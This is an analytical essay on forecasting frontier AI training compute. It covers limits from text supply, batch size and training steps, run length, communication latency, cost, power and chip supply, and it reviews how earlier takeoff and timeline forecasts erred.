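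Computer code is easier to get. Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing Python code into the training text can double the effective number of tokens, even for tasks that involve only natural language. At 20 tokens per parameter, doubling the tokens raises the compute limit fourfold.

### Why developers train on more text than is optimal

The rule of 20 tokens per parameter leaves out the compute needed to run the model after training, which is about 2N operations per token for a model with N parameters. A smaller model costs less per token to run, so developers often overtrain, meaning they train a smaller model on more text.

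Under the refitted law, a model half the optimal size can reach the same loss with only about 26% more training compute if it trains on 2.5 times as many tokens. Its ratio of tokens to parameters is then five times the optimum. The compute saved by running a smaller model offsets the extra training compute once users have put about 1.5 times as many tokens through it as the optimal run would have used for training. A popular model can pass that point within months. GPT-4's training set probably had around 13 trillion tokens if OpenAI followed the 2022 law. At OpenAI's reported 2024 rate, its output would exceed 1.5 times that amount in about five months.

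Published token counts confirm that developers overtrain. Villalobos and colleagues list 12 trillion tokens for Databricks' DBRX and 15 trillion for Meta's Llama 3. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was trained on 214 tokens per parameter, and the 8-billion-parameter version on almost 1,900. Developers of the largest models rarely publish token counts, but they probably overtrain less, because extra training is most expensive for the largest models.

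The next table takes 20 tokens per parameter as the optimum and shows what overtraining costs and where the text runs out.

| Tokens per parameter | Training compute relative to an optimal run with the same loss | Compute that uses 300 trillion tokens, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.0 times | 2.7 × 10^28 |
| 100 | 1.3 times | 5.4 × 10^27 |
| 200 | 1.6 times | 2.7 × 10^27 |
| 2,000 | 5.5 times | 2.7 × 10^26 |

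Villalobos and colleagues consider 100 tokens per parameter a reasonable assumption for frontier models, which puts the limit at about 6 × 10^27 FLOP, only about six times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. If the stock of text is 100 trillion tokens, the low end of its interval, the limit at this ratio is 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which the largest runs may already have passed. In Epoch AI's model of developers' costs and revenues, ratios of up to 2,000 could be profitable, depending on how much demand rises with performance. A frontier run at that ratio would need more text than the central estimate of the stock.

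### The limit predicted in 2022

Soon after the 2022 law appeared, forecasters predicted a shortage of training text. nostalgebraist estimated that about 3.2 trillion tokens of text were publicly available. Nardo calculated that typical training sets would reach such a cap in May 2025 on the historical trend, or in December 2023 if developers adopted the 2022 law. After that, all growth in compute would have to go into model size. Adopting the law would therefore have made parameter counts grow faster for a while, although it usually makes them grow more slowly.

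The cap was far too low. Google's PaLM 2, released in May 2023, had already used an estimated 4 trillion tokens, and Llama 3, released in April 2024, used almost five times the cap. Nardo's projection of demand, about 4.4 trillion tokens for a typical model of April 2024, was not too high.

In 2022, Epoch AI underestimated the supply of training text. It estimated that there were about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text and expected developers to use them up by 2024. It had assumed that good training text would be an even mix of web pages and curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Later work showed that carefully filtered web text can outperform curated text, which raised the estimate fivefold. The discovery that models can train on the same text several times raised it by a further factor of two to five.

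Both estimates failed because they counted too little text as usable. The current estimate could be wrong in the same way, but it could not rise as much. Even if all of the estimated 3,100 trillion tokens on the web were usable, the limit at 20 tokens per parameter would be 3 × 10^30 FLOP, about a hundred times the central estimate.

### Batch size and the number of training steps

Training time is the number of steps multiplied by the time each step takes. The number of steps is the number of tokens divided by the batch size, so it depends on how large a batch can get before it wastes data. Under the 2020 law, batch size grew almost as fast as the amount of data, so the number of steps grew only as C^0.03, where C is training compute.

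Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, measured the separate effects of data and model size on the critical batch size, which they defined as the batch size at which reaching a given loss takes 20% more tokens than with small batches. They trained models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters on web text. When data grew in proportion to model size (N), the critical batch size grew as N^0.47. When they held the data at 3.1 billion tokens, it grew only as N^0.087, so data must cause most of the growth. For a model of 302 million parameters trained on varying amounts of text (D), it grew as D^0.47.

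*Power Lines* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) reached the same conclusion using hundreds of models at the chip company Cerebras. The critical batch size followed a power law in the amount of data and did not depend on model size. The relation between critical batch size and loss that Kaplan and colleagues reported holds only when model size or the ratio of tokens to parameters is fixed. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) finds that the number of steps needed to reach a target loss also depends on data and very little on model size.

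Under the 2022 allocation, the number of training tokens D grows with compute C as C^0.5, so a critical batch size that scales as D^0.47 grows as C^0.235, nearly the same rate as the C^0.24 of the 2020 law. Because batches grow no faster than before, all the additional tokens require additional training steps.

| Assumption | Tokens | Batch size | Steps | Steps for 1,000 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
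| 2020 law | C^0.27 | C^0.24 | C^0.03 | 1.2 times |
| 2022 law, batch size grows as D^0.47 | C^0.5 | C^0.235 | C^0.265 | 6.2 times |
| 2022 law, batch size stops growing | C^0.5 | Constant | C^0.5 | 32 times |

Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, give a reason to take the last row seriously. They took saved copies of two models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, from different points in training and trained each copy for another 2 billion tokens at each of several batch sizes. The critical batch size, meaning the largest that didn't noticeably raise the loss, was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly and levelled off at around 17 million tokens for both models.

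Merrill and colleagues are unsure whether this pattern fits a critical batch size that grows with roughly the square root of data. A longer run spends more of its time at the plateau, which raises the average critical batch size, but not above the plateau. However, training each copy for longer might have given higher values. Their measurements come from training runs of hundreds of billions of tokens, so the critical batch size could rise further at larger scales.

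For a run on 300 trillion tokens, Zhang and colleagues' law gives a batch of about 150 million tokens and about 2 million steps. With batches of 17 million tokens, the same run takes 18 million steps.

Developers can use a batch above the critical size, but they pay for it in data. Bergsma and colleagues use the relation

D = D_min × (1 + B/B_crit)

where D_min is the number of tokens needed with very small batches and B_crit is the critical size. At B = B_crit, the run needs twice the minimum number of tokens. At a fifth of that batch size, it needs only 20% more than the minimum, which is the point that Zhang and colleagues call critical, but it takes three times as many steps. A developer short of text would thus have to use smaller batches and accept a longer run. Overtraining eases the time limit because more data allows larger batches and a smaller model needs less work per token, but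 it uses up the text sooner.

Training methods can also reduce the number of steps. Merrill and colleagues started a run with small batches and doubled the batch size as the critical batch size rose. Their 1-billion-parameter model reached a slightly lower loss than the original run with 43% fewer steps.

### The economic limit on run length

Epoch AI estimates that training runs lengthen by a factor of 1.4 each year (90% interval 1.3 to 1.5), based on 38 models that were among the five largest when they were released. This trend can't continue for long, because a developer that starts a very long run commits itself to hardware and algorithms that soon become outdated.

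A simple model shows where the limit comes from. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a certain date. A run of d years gives it d years of computation, but with the technology available at the start. If hardware and algorithms together improve by a factor of e^g a year, the effective compute at the deadline is proportional to

d · e^(−gd)

which is largest when d = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and that hardware delivers 1.35 times as much computation per dollar. Together that is a factor of 4.05 a year, or g = 1.4, so the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. This matches Epoch AI's own figure, which has an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

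On the current trend, runs reach that length around 2027. GPT-6 Astra reportedly trained for 90 to 120 days. If that is correct, its run was much shorter than the roughly seven months the trend implies for September 2026.

The limit on training time is soft. In the simple model, a run of six months or a year still gives 94% of the maximum effective compute. Epoch AI leaves out budget growth, which would favour shorter runs, because it thinks developers can add new chips during a run.

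The limit on training time doesn't depend directly on any scaling exponent, but the revised exponents make it harder to meet because they require more training steps. If compute grows fivefold a year, the number of steps would grow only 5% a year under the 2020 law. Under the revised exponents, it grows about 1.5-fold a year if the critical batch size grows as D^0.47, and 2.2-fold if the critical batch size stays constant. Lengthening runs 1.4-fold a year makes room for most of the 1.5-fold increase. Once runs stop getting longer, developers have to make each step faster every year, even as the amount of computation per step grows.

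### Communication and latency

The usual way to shorten a training step is to divide it among more chips. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, modelled the limits of this approach. For a three-month run with the technology of the time, they found that utilization starts to fall at about 10^28 FLOP and that runs above about 10^31 FLOP are impossible even at low utilization.

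Utilization falls because dividing the work reduces each chip's arithmetic faster than its communication. Most of the computation in training is multiplying large matrices, which developers can split into blocks. If eight times as many chips share the work, each chip does an eighth as much arithmetic but still moves a quarter as much data as before. Beyond some number of chips, each one spends much of its time waiting for data.

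The limit at 10^31 FLOP comes instead from the minimum time that every message between chips takes, however small the message. Layers and training steps have to run in sequence, because each layer needs the output of the layer before it and each step needs the parameters from the previous step. Each step therefore takes a minimum time that more chips can't reduce, and the whole run takes at least that time multiplied by the number of steps. In a three-month run on 300 trillion tokens, each step can take 3.8 seconds if there are 2 million steps, but only 0.4 seconds if there are 18 million.

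Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that faster connections between chips could raise the limits by at most about two orders of magnitude. Larger gains would need bigger batches or wider models with fewer layers. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's shape hardly affects its loss, which suggests that shallower models are possible, but offsetting the 3% rise in loss they reported would take a lot of extra compute at frontier scale.

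Utilization starts to fall close to the data limit of 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP. The latency limit is much higher. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^31 FLOP would need almost 6 quadrillion tokens, or 19 times the effective stock of public text.

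## When larger training budgets become feasible

A training budget becomes feasible when at least one developer can obtain the money, chips, power and time for the run. The dates in the table are extrapolations from two public estimates of past runs, assuming constant growth rates, and are not published forecasts. The estimates are 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4 in July 2025 and just under 10^27 FLOP for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

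| Training compute | From Grok 4, fivefold a year | From Grok 4, 2.5-fold | From GPT-6 Astra, fivefold | From GPT-6 Astra, 3.6-fold | From GPT-6 Astra, 2.5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | Late 2025 | Early 2026 | Reached | Reached | Reached |
| 10^28 FLOP | Mid-2027 | Late 2028 | Early 2028 | Mid-2028 | Early 2029 |
| 10^29 FLOP | Late 2028 | Early 2031 | Mid-2029 | Early 2030 | Late 2031 |
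| 10^30 FLOP | Early 2030 | Late 2033 | Late 2030 | Early 2032 | Early 2034 |

The fivefold rate is the measured trend, and the 3.6-fold rate is what that trend would be if runs stopped getting longer. The slowest rate, 2.5-fold, is the growth Epoch AI reports in the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter. The compute used in the largest run would grow at about that rate if the run's share of new chips and its length stayed the same.

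Projecting from GPT-6 Astra instead of Grok 4 makes the dates about nine months later at fivefold annual growth and five months later at 2.5-fold, because training compute reached 10^27 FLOP later than either projection from Grok 4 predicted. The largest public estimate took 14 months to double, which is growth of only 1.8-fold a year. The estimates for both models are weak. Epoch AI's *Grok 4 training resources* bases its figure largely on xAI's public statements, which it describes as often vague. If GPT-6 Astra used three times the estimated compute, growth since Grok 4 was 4.7-fold a year, and every later date becomes eight months earlier at fivefold growth or 14 months earlier at 2.5-fold. A larger run may also be under way, as SpaceX was training Grok 5 at its Colossus 2 data centre in May 2026, according to a company filing quoted by Willison (2026).

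### Cost and chip supply

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of frontier training runs grows 3.5-fold a year and that the performance per dollar of AI chips grows 1.49-fold. Multiplying these rates gives 5.2-fold annual growth in compute, so the fivefold path assumes that spending keeps rising as fast as it has.

A tenfold increase in compute takes 1.4 years on that path. Chips become 1.8 times as cost-effective in that time, so the cost of the largest run rises 5.7-fold. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year instead, the same increase takes 2.5 years and the cost rises 3.7-fold. If GPT-6 Astra's run cost $1 billion, a run of 10^29 FLOP would cost about $32 billion on the faster path and $14 billion on the slower one. A run of 10^30 FLOP would cost about $180 billion and $50 billion, respectively.

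Developers' budgets are growing quickly enough to make the first of these increases plausible. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, up from $433 million in all of 2023. But a final training run accounts for only a small part of a developer's compute spending. In *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* (2025), John Crox cites an Epoch AI estimate of $400 million for training GPT-4.5, compared with $7 billion for all of OpenAI's compute in 2024. If the largest run keeps that share, about 6%, a developer would need an annual compute budget of about $560 billion to fund a $32 billion run.

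Chip supply is growing more slowly than the largest runs. The computing power of chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, but has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the compute used in record runs grows fivefold a year and the runs stay the same length, their share of new chips must double every year. According to Epoch AI, chip performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Real training budgets may therefore rise in steps around new chip generations.

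### Power and the largest data centres

According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, the site had the same peak computing speed as about 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips in August 2026, with 946 megawatts of power for computing equipment and a capital cost of $35.8 billion.

The next table uses those figures to estimate the site each budget requires, assuming a run of 8.6 months (the economic limit from the previous section), 10^15 operations a second per H100-equivalent, and 40% utilization.

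| Training compute | H100-equivalents | Power | Capital cost at 2026 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 110,000 | 0.09 gigawatts | $3.6 billion |
| 10^28 FLOP | 1.1 million | 0.9 gigawatts | $36 billion |
| 10^29 FLOP | 11 million | 9 gigawatts | $360 billion |
| 10^30 FLOP | 110 million | 94 gigawatts | $3.6 trillion |

Colossus 2 was therefore large enough in August 2026 to complete a 10^28 FLOP run by the following spring, if its owner had devoted the whole site to one model. The hardware for the first row beyond GPT-6 Astra exists, and its dates depend on how developers use that hardware.

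A run of 10^29 FLOP needs ten times as much capacity and would have to start in late 2028 to finish in mid-2029. Epoch AI finds that developers take about 2.1 years to build a gigawatt-scale data centre, so construction would have to begin around September 2026. If the cost of the whole site fell in line with the price of chip performance, the site would cost about $150 billion by the time the run started. On the same assumption, a site for a run of 10^30 FLOP in late 2030 would cost about $840 billion. More efficient chips would also reduce the power requirement, and a developer could divide the run among several sites.

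*Largest AI Data Center* (Cottier, 2026) reports that the record for the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. Training runs also became 1.4 times longer each year, which raised the combined growth to 4.6-fold, close to the fivefold trend. Once runs stop getting longer, training compute at a single site can grow only as fast as the site does.

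The record is also likely to stall for a while. *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a repost of Epoch AI updates, includes a projection that no site will have meaningfully more capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, with a return to the trend in late 2027 or early 2028. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. A full-length run there could reach 3.3 × 10^28 FLOP by September 2028, when the fivefold path from GPT-6 Astra reaches 2.7 × 10^28. Staying on the path would take about four fifths of Hyperion, the largest expected site, for almost nine months.

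If the single-site record then kept doubling every seven months, a site could complete 10^29 FLOP around September 2029 and 10^30 around August 2031. The fivefold path reaches 10^29 at about the same time and 10^30 about eight months earlier.

The two largest budgets also exceed the 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP or so at which compute-optimal pretraining runs out of public text.

### How much of the world's compute one developer can use

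Developers can also get more compute by taking a larger share of existing chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. The five frontier developers with the most compute probably used less than half between them. The rest served cloud customers, recommendation systems, smaller developers and other kinds of AI.

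Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for each of the five in December 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
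| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

Under the same assumptions, OpenAI's chips could have completed about 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP in 8.6 months. GPT-6 Astra used about 6% of that. OpenAI could not have used all of its chips for one run, because serving its products took about half of its compute in 2025 and research experiments took much of the rest. But it could support a run several times larger than Astra's without new chips by moving compute from other uses.

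OpenAI's capacity has also grown faster than the world's. The electrical power of its data centres rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 the year after that. Its computing power quadrupled each year, because newer chips do more per watt. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of world compute and continue to quadruple their capacity each year while the total triples. Their combined share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five.

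After that, they could grow only as fast as the total. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold annual growth would then require the world to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres every year, even after allowing for cheaper computing. Spending was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1% of gross world product. Doubling it each year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI starts to accelerate the economy dramatically.

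The largest cloud companies have been increasing capital spending by about 70% a year. With price-performance improving 1.49-fold annually, the computing power they buy grows 2.5-fold a year, which matches the growth in chip sales. The slower path in the first table is therefore a reasonable estimate for when leading developers can no longer increase their share of computing power. Growth could be slower still. A forum comment under the heading *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* predicts training systems of 2 gigawatts in 2028, instead of the 5 gigawatts implied by the recent trend, and eventually growth little faster than price-performance. At 1.49-fold a year, a tenfold increase would take 5.8 years.

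### What Epoch AI expects by 2030

In its 2024 report *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, Epoch AI examined how electric power, chip manufacturing, data and latency could limit larger training runs. It concluded that runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. Training compute was then growing about fourfold a year. Epoch AI found that power was most likely to limit that growth first, followed by chip manufacturing capacity.

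Training compute for the largest run would have to grow 3.4-fold a year from GPT-6 Astra's level to reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030. With fivefold annual growth it would reach that level a year earlier, and with 2.5-fold growth not until mid-2032. The estimate is therefore still consistent with the trend, even if runs stop getting longer, but not with compute growing only as fast as chip sales.

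Epoch AI's later publications differ in emphasis. On its trends page, updated in November 2026, Epoch AI expects current trends to continue through 2030. Its May 2026 article on developers' share of compute argues that these trends can't continue for long without a transformation of the economy, though it expects a slowdown rather than an abrupt stop. Even with constant spending, developers could keep adding to their stock of chips for years, and the chips would still improve.

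Crox's estimates of the constraints are similar. He puts the power limit at about 10^29 FLOP, the limits from chips and data at about 10^30 and the latency limit at about 10^31. He also assumes that growth in compute slows to threefold in 2027, 2.75-fold in 2028 and 2.5-fold in 2030. Applied to GPT-6 Astra, that schedule gives 10^29 FLOP in early 2031. He expected the data centres for frontier training in 2027 to cost about $10 billion, but later accepted that this was probably too low. Colossus 2 had cost more than three times as much by August 2026.

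### Affordable runs that developers don't carry out

A developer that can afford a larger run may still choose a smaller one, as OpenAI probably did when it trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5.

Developers also delay large runs until they are confident in the method. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said in an interview quoted by Transformer that experiments are essential before a company commits to a long and costly pretraining run. Grok 4 illustrates the risk, because reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller models even though it was trained on more data than any earlier model.

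Renting out chips can be more attractive than using them. Under agreements described in SpaceX's filing, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. SpaceX, which has the largest known site, has committed part of its capacity to a competitor, though either side can end the agreements with 90 days' notice.

Pausing training for safety reasons or because of a new law delays a run but doesn't change when it becomes affordable. If a developer pauses for two months and resumes with the same chips, the model is finished two months later. If it keeps buying chips during the pause, it can recover some of that time by using a larger cluster. Forecasters should add these delays to the feasibility date without changing the growth rate, unless they expect pauses to become longer or more frequent as runs grow.

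### How earlier forecasts went wrong

Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff speeds model extends Cotra's approach by including the effect of AI on AI research. It originally predicted full automation of the economy around 2040. Crox's review replaced its assumptions with measurements from Epoch AI and found that effective compute was growing about 12-fold a year rather than 2.5-fold.

Scott Alexander discusses the review in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* but gives different numbers. He reports that effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra and Davidson had expected 3.6-fold. The next table separates growth in compute from growth in algorithmic efficiency. Alexander's assumed figure for compute follows from his other two, and Crox's assumed figures come from the model settings Crox lists.

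| Account | Compute, assumed | Algorithms, assumed | Compute, measured | Algorithms, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander | 2.8-fold | 1.3-fold | 3.6-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Crox | 1.9-fold | 1.25-fold | 4- to 5-fold | 3-fold |

Alexander attributes most of the error to algorithmic progress, which accounts for about three quarters of it on a logarithmic scale in his figures but only a little more than half in Crox's. Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 also give 1.9-fold growth in compute, so Alexander's higher figure may describe the years before that. Crox's more even division is therefore more suitable for a forecast that extends beyond 2025. Alexander's and Crox's measured growth rates for compute are both at or below Epoch AI's current estimate of fivefold.

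Cotra's error in estimating algorithmic progress began with her choice of evidence. She relied mainly on a study by Hernandez and Brown, who found that image classifiers in 2019 could match the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 model, with 44 times less compute. The compute needed had halved every 16 months, a 1.7-fold improvement each year. Cotra then lowered the rate because she expected slower progress on a transformative task than on a narrow one with a clear benchmark. Alexander points to later evidence that progress is faster on difficult tasks, where researchers have not yet found the easy improvements. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this input than on any other major one.

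Alexander quotes Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who identified a related weakness. Cotra treated the rates of progress in hardware and algorithms as single values instead of distributions that change over time, which made the model overconfident. It gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as the median in 2026.

Other forecasters did no better than Cotra. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute put inputs from a 2022 forecasting tournament into Cotra's model. Cotra's own inputs had given a probability of about 46% that the compute for transformative AI would be attainable by 2050. The median inputs from the tournament's superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, gave 35% by 2070. By 2023, some of those inputs already looked inaccurate, even though the superforecasters had made them two years after Cotra made hers and were predicting values for an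 earlier date.

Crox also lowered the compute requirement for full automation from 10^36 FLOP in Davidson's original settings to 2 × 10^32 FLOP with 2022 algorithms. He inferred the new figure after judging that AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. The new growth rates alone move the model's date from 2040 to late 2034. The new requirement alone moves it to 2032, and both together move it to late 2028. After considering several scenarios, Crox's overall estimate is around 2030. The growth rates are based on measurements, but the 5,000-fold reduction in the requirement depends on a judgement that Crox describes as hard to ground in data.

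### How fast algorithms are improving

Epoch AI uses a threefold annual rate of algorithmic progress, with an interval of twofold to sixfold. Its rate is close to the 2.83-fold rate from Ho and colleagues. Crox thought reasoning models might have raised the rate to tenfold or more, but left this out of his central estimate.

The forum post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* gives a much higher figure for how quickly later models match an existing level of capability with less compute. In the discussion, the author acknowledges that a few models, such as Grok 3, strongly influence some of the results, and prefers the median because it is less sensitive to them. The analysis also leaves out proprietary models without good compute estimates, and the author expects this to bias the rate downwards.

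The threefold and 60-fold figures may both be accurate for what they measure. Matching an existing capability is easier than reaching a new one, because developers can train on the outputs of stronger models and already know the goal is achievable. A forecast of the first system to reach a new capability should therefore stay closer to Epoch AI's threefold estimate. The 60-fold rate is more relevant to how soon other developers can match it.

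Algorithmic progress brings forward the date when a fixed capability target becomes feasible, but it does not change the dates in the first table, because those are based on counts of physical operations.

### Exponents and other inputs compared in years

Suppose a target needs 100,000 times as much effective compute as GPT-6 Astra, or 10^32 FLOP with 2026 algorithms. If compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and reaches the target after 4.3 years, in late 2030. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year instead, reaching the target takes 5.7 years. The table shows how much changing one input moves each date. The factors for the exponent revisions come from the earlier comparison of fixed model size and fixed loss.

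| Input changed | Change in requirement | Shift if compute grows fivefold | Shift if compute grows 2.5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's effective horizon, from short to long | 10 million times | 6.0 years later | 8.0 years later |
| Loss exponent, from 0.178 to 0.10 | 8,000 times | 3.3 years later | 4.5 years later |
| Data rule for a fixed model size, from 2020 compute-optimal to 2022 | 1,400 times | 2.7 years later | 3.6 years later |
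| 2022 loss formula, from published to refitted, at 21,000 tokens | 1/400 | 2.2 years earlier | 3.0 years earlier |
| Algorithmic progress, from 3-fold to 60-fold | None | 2.2 years earlier | 3.4 years earlier |
| Algorithmic progress, from 3-fold to Cotra's 1.3-fold | None | 1.9 years later | 4.1 years later |
| Compute growth, from 5-fold to 2.5-fold | None | 1.5 years later | Already included |
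| Data rule for a fixed model size, from Cotra's to 2022 | 10 times | 10 months later | 14 months later |
| Algorithmic progress, from 3-fold to 2-fold | None | 9 months later | 17 months later |
| Compute of GPT-6 Astra, if the estimate is three times too high | None | 5 months later | 7 months later |
| Allocation exponent for a fixed model size, from 0.513 to 0.54 | 0.6 times | 3 months earlier | 3 months earlier |

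The choice of target affects the forecast date more than any other input. Among the exponents, the loss exponent has the largest effect because its remaining uncertainty, when extrapolated this far, spans almost four orders of magnitude in compute. Revising Cotra's data rule delays the date by less than a year.

The rows for a fixed model size probably understate the delay, because some algorithmic progress doesn't apply to them. With no algorithmic progress and compute growing fivefold a year, the 1,400-fold increase takes 4.5 years.

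Errors in growth rates also compound. If compute grew only 2.5-fold a year and algorithms improved only 1.3-fold, the target would take 9.8 years to reach instead of 4.3. These rates are close to those in Davidson's original model, which is why modest errors in two inputs moved its date so far.

The order of the table depends on how far away the target is. A tenfold higher requirement delays any target by ten months, but the delay from slower growth increases with every order of magnitude still to cover. For a target 100 times GPT-6 Astra's compute, cutting compute growth from fivefold to 2.5-fold adds only seven months, less than the revision of Cotra's data rule. The two delays are equal at about 800 times Astra's compute, and beyond that slower growth causes the longer delay.
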